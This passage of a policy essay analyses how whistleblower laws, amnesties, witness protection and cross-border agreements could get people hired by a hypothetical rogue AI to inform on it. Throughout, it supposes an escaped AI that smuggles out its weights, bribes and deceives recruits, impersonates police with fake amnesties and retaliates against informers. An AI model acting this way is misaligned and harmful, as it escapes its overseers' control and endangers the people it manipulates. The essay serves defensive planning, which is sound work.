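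California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a risk counts as catastrophic under the law only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft described by LawAI set the casualty threshold at 100 people but also protected contractors, whom the final law does not cover.

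The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report security failures, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Senate and House versions in May 2025, and both remain pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*. Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation in general. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

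Even the federal bill leaves out some people who might see a rogue AI early. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill doesn't cover researchers at outside testing organisations, who often examine a model without being the developer's employees or contractors. They want the bill to cover anyone with access to a system under a written agreement.

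A rogue AI's hired accomplices would fall outside both laws. They may have no employer to sue, and they can't recover lost wages from an escaped AI. More importantly, neither law offers leniency for crimes the whistleblower helped commit. Ganz and Koch recommend adding immunity from criminal and civil liability for protected disclosures, but that would cover only the disclosure itself. An engineer who had smuggled out an AI's weights could still go to prison for the smuggling.

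One existing American law covers more people, protecting couriers as well as engineers. Gitau and colleagues note that it is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against anyone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This might deter a person the AI had hired to carry out a retaliatory attack, but it can't deter the AI itself.

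Whistleblower laws would still matter for insiders, whose information is usually the most valuable. An innocent employee can have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Someone who notices an AI bribing a colleague would be more likely to report it if the law clearly protected their job, shares and visa, and the report might expose the colleague before any amnesty was needed.

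### Fake officers and fake amnesties

A recruit who wants to accept an amnesty first has to find out whether the offer is real. Russian services already exploit this uncertainty in Ukraine by copying the reporting chatbot of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and posing as its officers. The SBU's *SSU warns of escalating ‘false flag’ recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians* describes victims who receive a forged summons through a messaging app, then a call from a supposed investigator who offers to close the case if they carry out a task. Other victims first exchange messages with a woman on a dating site. A false officer then accuses them of contact with an enemy agent and suggests that they cooperate to avoid prosecution.

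Callers still used the method in 2026, with forged signatures of senior officials and personal data from online shops' customer databases. *SSU warns* (2026), from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), reports that the SBU and the police uncovered dozens of such attempts that year. Some callers accuse people of buying medicine from Russian websites. The tasks callers assign include carrying parcels, watching someone and setting fire to a military vehicle.

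These false officers offer to make a criminal case disappear in exchange for cooperation, which amounts to a fake amnesty. A rogue AI could make similar offers to many people at once, using a convincing voice and documents that fit each person's history. It could also use a fake amnesty to test loyalty, since a courier who responded would reveal that they were ready to talk to the authorities.

A small doubt that the channel is real could keep people quiet. For the pieceworker with the better offer, reporting was worth −$1,000 and staying −$5,000. If reporting to a fake channel brought no amnesty or reward, and carried a one in five chance of retaliation and the usual 5 percent risk that the police catch the worker anyway, it would be worth −$110,000. The worker would then stay quiet if they thought there was more than about a 4 percent chance that the channel was fake.

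To counter impostors, the SBU gives the public a simple, memorable rule that it never sends official documents through messaging apps or sets dubious tasks. But a recruit who stays in place as an informant needs instructions from the police. Officers would have to give these in person, after first meeting the recruit somewhere an impostor couldn't easily imitate.

An AI can copy a website in seconds, but to fake a police station it would need a building and several willing people. Recruits have reported in person before, as the student in Ternopil did. Going to a station works less well for recruits who live far from one, distrust the local police or have no right to be in the country. They might prefer to go through a lawyer, doctor or priest they already know.

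Phone lines are easier to use, but it is harder to check that they are genuine. The SBU's two warnings list different phone numbers, and a citizen who found both might wonder whether one was a trap. A short number that never changes, shown on printed notices in post offices, would be harder to fake.

### Whether the AI could find a protected witness

Witness protection has kept thousands of Americans safe from the mafia, which usually can't find a witness unless someone recognises them or leaks a file. A rogue AI might be able to find a defector without breaking into the protection programme's own records, by searching other hacked databases and comparing old photographs with new ones.

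Keeping those records on paper would make it harder to connect the old name with the new one. But it wouldn't hide the new identity, because the person would still need a bank account, a driving licence and perhaps a school place for a child, all of which create electronic records. An adult whose records go back only a few months might be easy to pick out.

But few pieceworkers would need a new identity. They mainly need the AI not to learn that they have talked, so the most sensitive record is their report. An officer could write it by hand and lock it away, but then nobody in another city could match it with a report about the same storage unit. As a compromise, the officer could enter the address, date and payment details into a searchable system and keep the informant's name on paper. That would not protect an informant who was the only person who knew the address.

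Police have long kept informants' names separate from their reports. No one appears to have tested whether this would keep the names hidden from an AI that could read most of a police force's computers.

### Offers that cross borders

An AI can hire one person in Warsaw, another in Leipzig and a third in Ohio to do parts of the same job. A recruit may also break the laws of a country they have never visited, for example by opening an account there. An amnesty from the Polish government would not stop an American prosecutor from charging the recruit.

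Each additional country that must honour the offer makes it less believable. If the pieceworker needs two countries to honour the amnesty and thinks each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that both will is about 90 percent, which is below the 93 percent at which this worker stops reporting. With five countries, the chance is about 77 percent.

In much of Europe, the Schengen Convention prevents a person whose case has finally ended in one member country from being tried for the same acts in another. In Gözütok and Brügge (2003), the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to cases that prosecutors had closed without trial after the suspects made a payment. A formal settlement in Poland could therefore protect a courier from trial in Germany, but an officer's informal assurance that nobody would press charges probably wouldn't.

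For an amnesty to protect recruits abroad, states would need to agree to honour one another's amnesties, and no such agreement seems to exist for people who have worked for a rogue AI. Governments might be reluctant to let a foreign prosecutor forgive crimes against their own citizens. They could start with minor offences, such as renting property under a false pretext, and leave out violent crimes. Countries whose leaders had made a deal with the AI would stay outside the agreement, and recruits there would have to reach another country or one of its embassies.

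### Who recruits expect to win

An amnesty is worth little if the government that granted it is about to lose power to the AI. Recruits would therefore consider whether the defenders are likely to win as well as whether they are honest.

Take a paid accomplice who has leased a building for the AI. If the defenders win, informing leaves this person $50,000 better off, while staying silent brings a risk of prison as bad as losing $100,000. If the AI wins, it takes revenge on informers, a loss of $500,000, and gives loyal helpers $20,000. With *w* as the chance that the defenders win, informing is the better choice when

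50*w* − 500(1 − *w*) > −100*w* + 20(1 − *w*).

This holds when *w* is above about 78 percent. The accomplice stays silent even if they think the defenders are twice as likely to win as the AI.

Secrecy lowers this threshold considerably. If a victorious AI had only a one in five chance of discovering who had informed, and otherwise paid the informer like any loyal helper, *w* would have to exceed only about 41 percent. So even if defenders can't persuade recruits that the AI is losing, they may still persuade them that it won't find out who informed.

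The AI's plans for its helpers matter just as much. An accomplice who believes that a victorious AI would kill everyone, or break its promises to all its helpers, gains nothing by staying loyal if the AI wins. Informing is then the better choice however small the defenders' chances are, because the choice affects the accomplice's fate only if the defenders win. Fear of the AI's victory keeps people loyal only if they expect the AI to reward loyal helpers and punish those who informed, as in Karnofsky's scenario of sincere promises.

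Defections can lead to more defections, because recruits who hear that others are leaving may conclude that the AI is losing. Defections in South Vietnam fell during the Tet Offensive and rose after it failed. An AI's isolated recruits would depend on the news to judge who was winning, and the AI could send them forged reports of its successes. Defenders might be tempted to exaggerate their own successes, but a recruit who caught them doing so would have another reason to doubt the amnesty.

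### What defenders could prepare

Governments could make an amnesty more believable by passing it before any rogue AI starts hiring. Lawyers would then have time to explain the law and courts would have time to apply it to lesser cases, whereas a law passed in an emergency looks like a panicked bargain. LawAI similarly argues that whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward after seeing news of a clear statute. Governments have tried the idea against other opponents, as in Italy's law on mafia witnesses and the American policy on cartels, but no country appears to have enacted such an offer for an AI's recruits.

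The offer would need careful wording, since many recruits wouldn't know that they had worked for an AI. A safer offer would be defined by conduct and cover anyone who had done a job for a client they couldn't identify and who reported it before the police contacted them. Couriers for human criminals would then use it too. That might be acceptable, since their information would also be useful, as long as the amnesty excluded serious violence.

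Immunity could avoid the commitment problem by taking effect as soon as the person reports, instead of depending on a prosecutor's later opinion of how much the information helped. The recruit could leave the station with a signed paper copy of the immunity agreement. This would sometimes reward people who knew nothing of value, but a pieceworker can't tell in advance whether an address will matter.

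Prompt payment would further reduce the need for trust. With the poor offer, the pieceworker would have needed a reward of more than $390,000, because they thought they had only an even chance of getting it. If an officer paid on the spot, about $195,000 would be enough. That is still far too much to pay for one address, so prompt payment can't replace a credible amnesty and protection from revenge. The nearest precedent for prompt payment is South Vietnam's payments to defectors for weapons. Paying in cash would leave no deposit for the AI to notice.

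Defenders would also need to respond quickly. Ganz and Koch cite the European Union's whistleblowing rules, which require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. They think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. A courier's information could be useless after seven days if the AI had moved on, so an office taking such reports would need staff who could act the same day.
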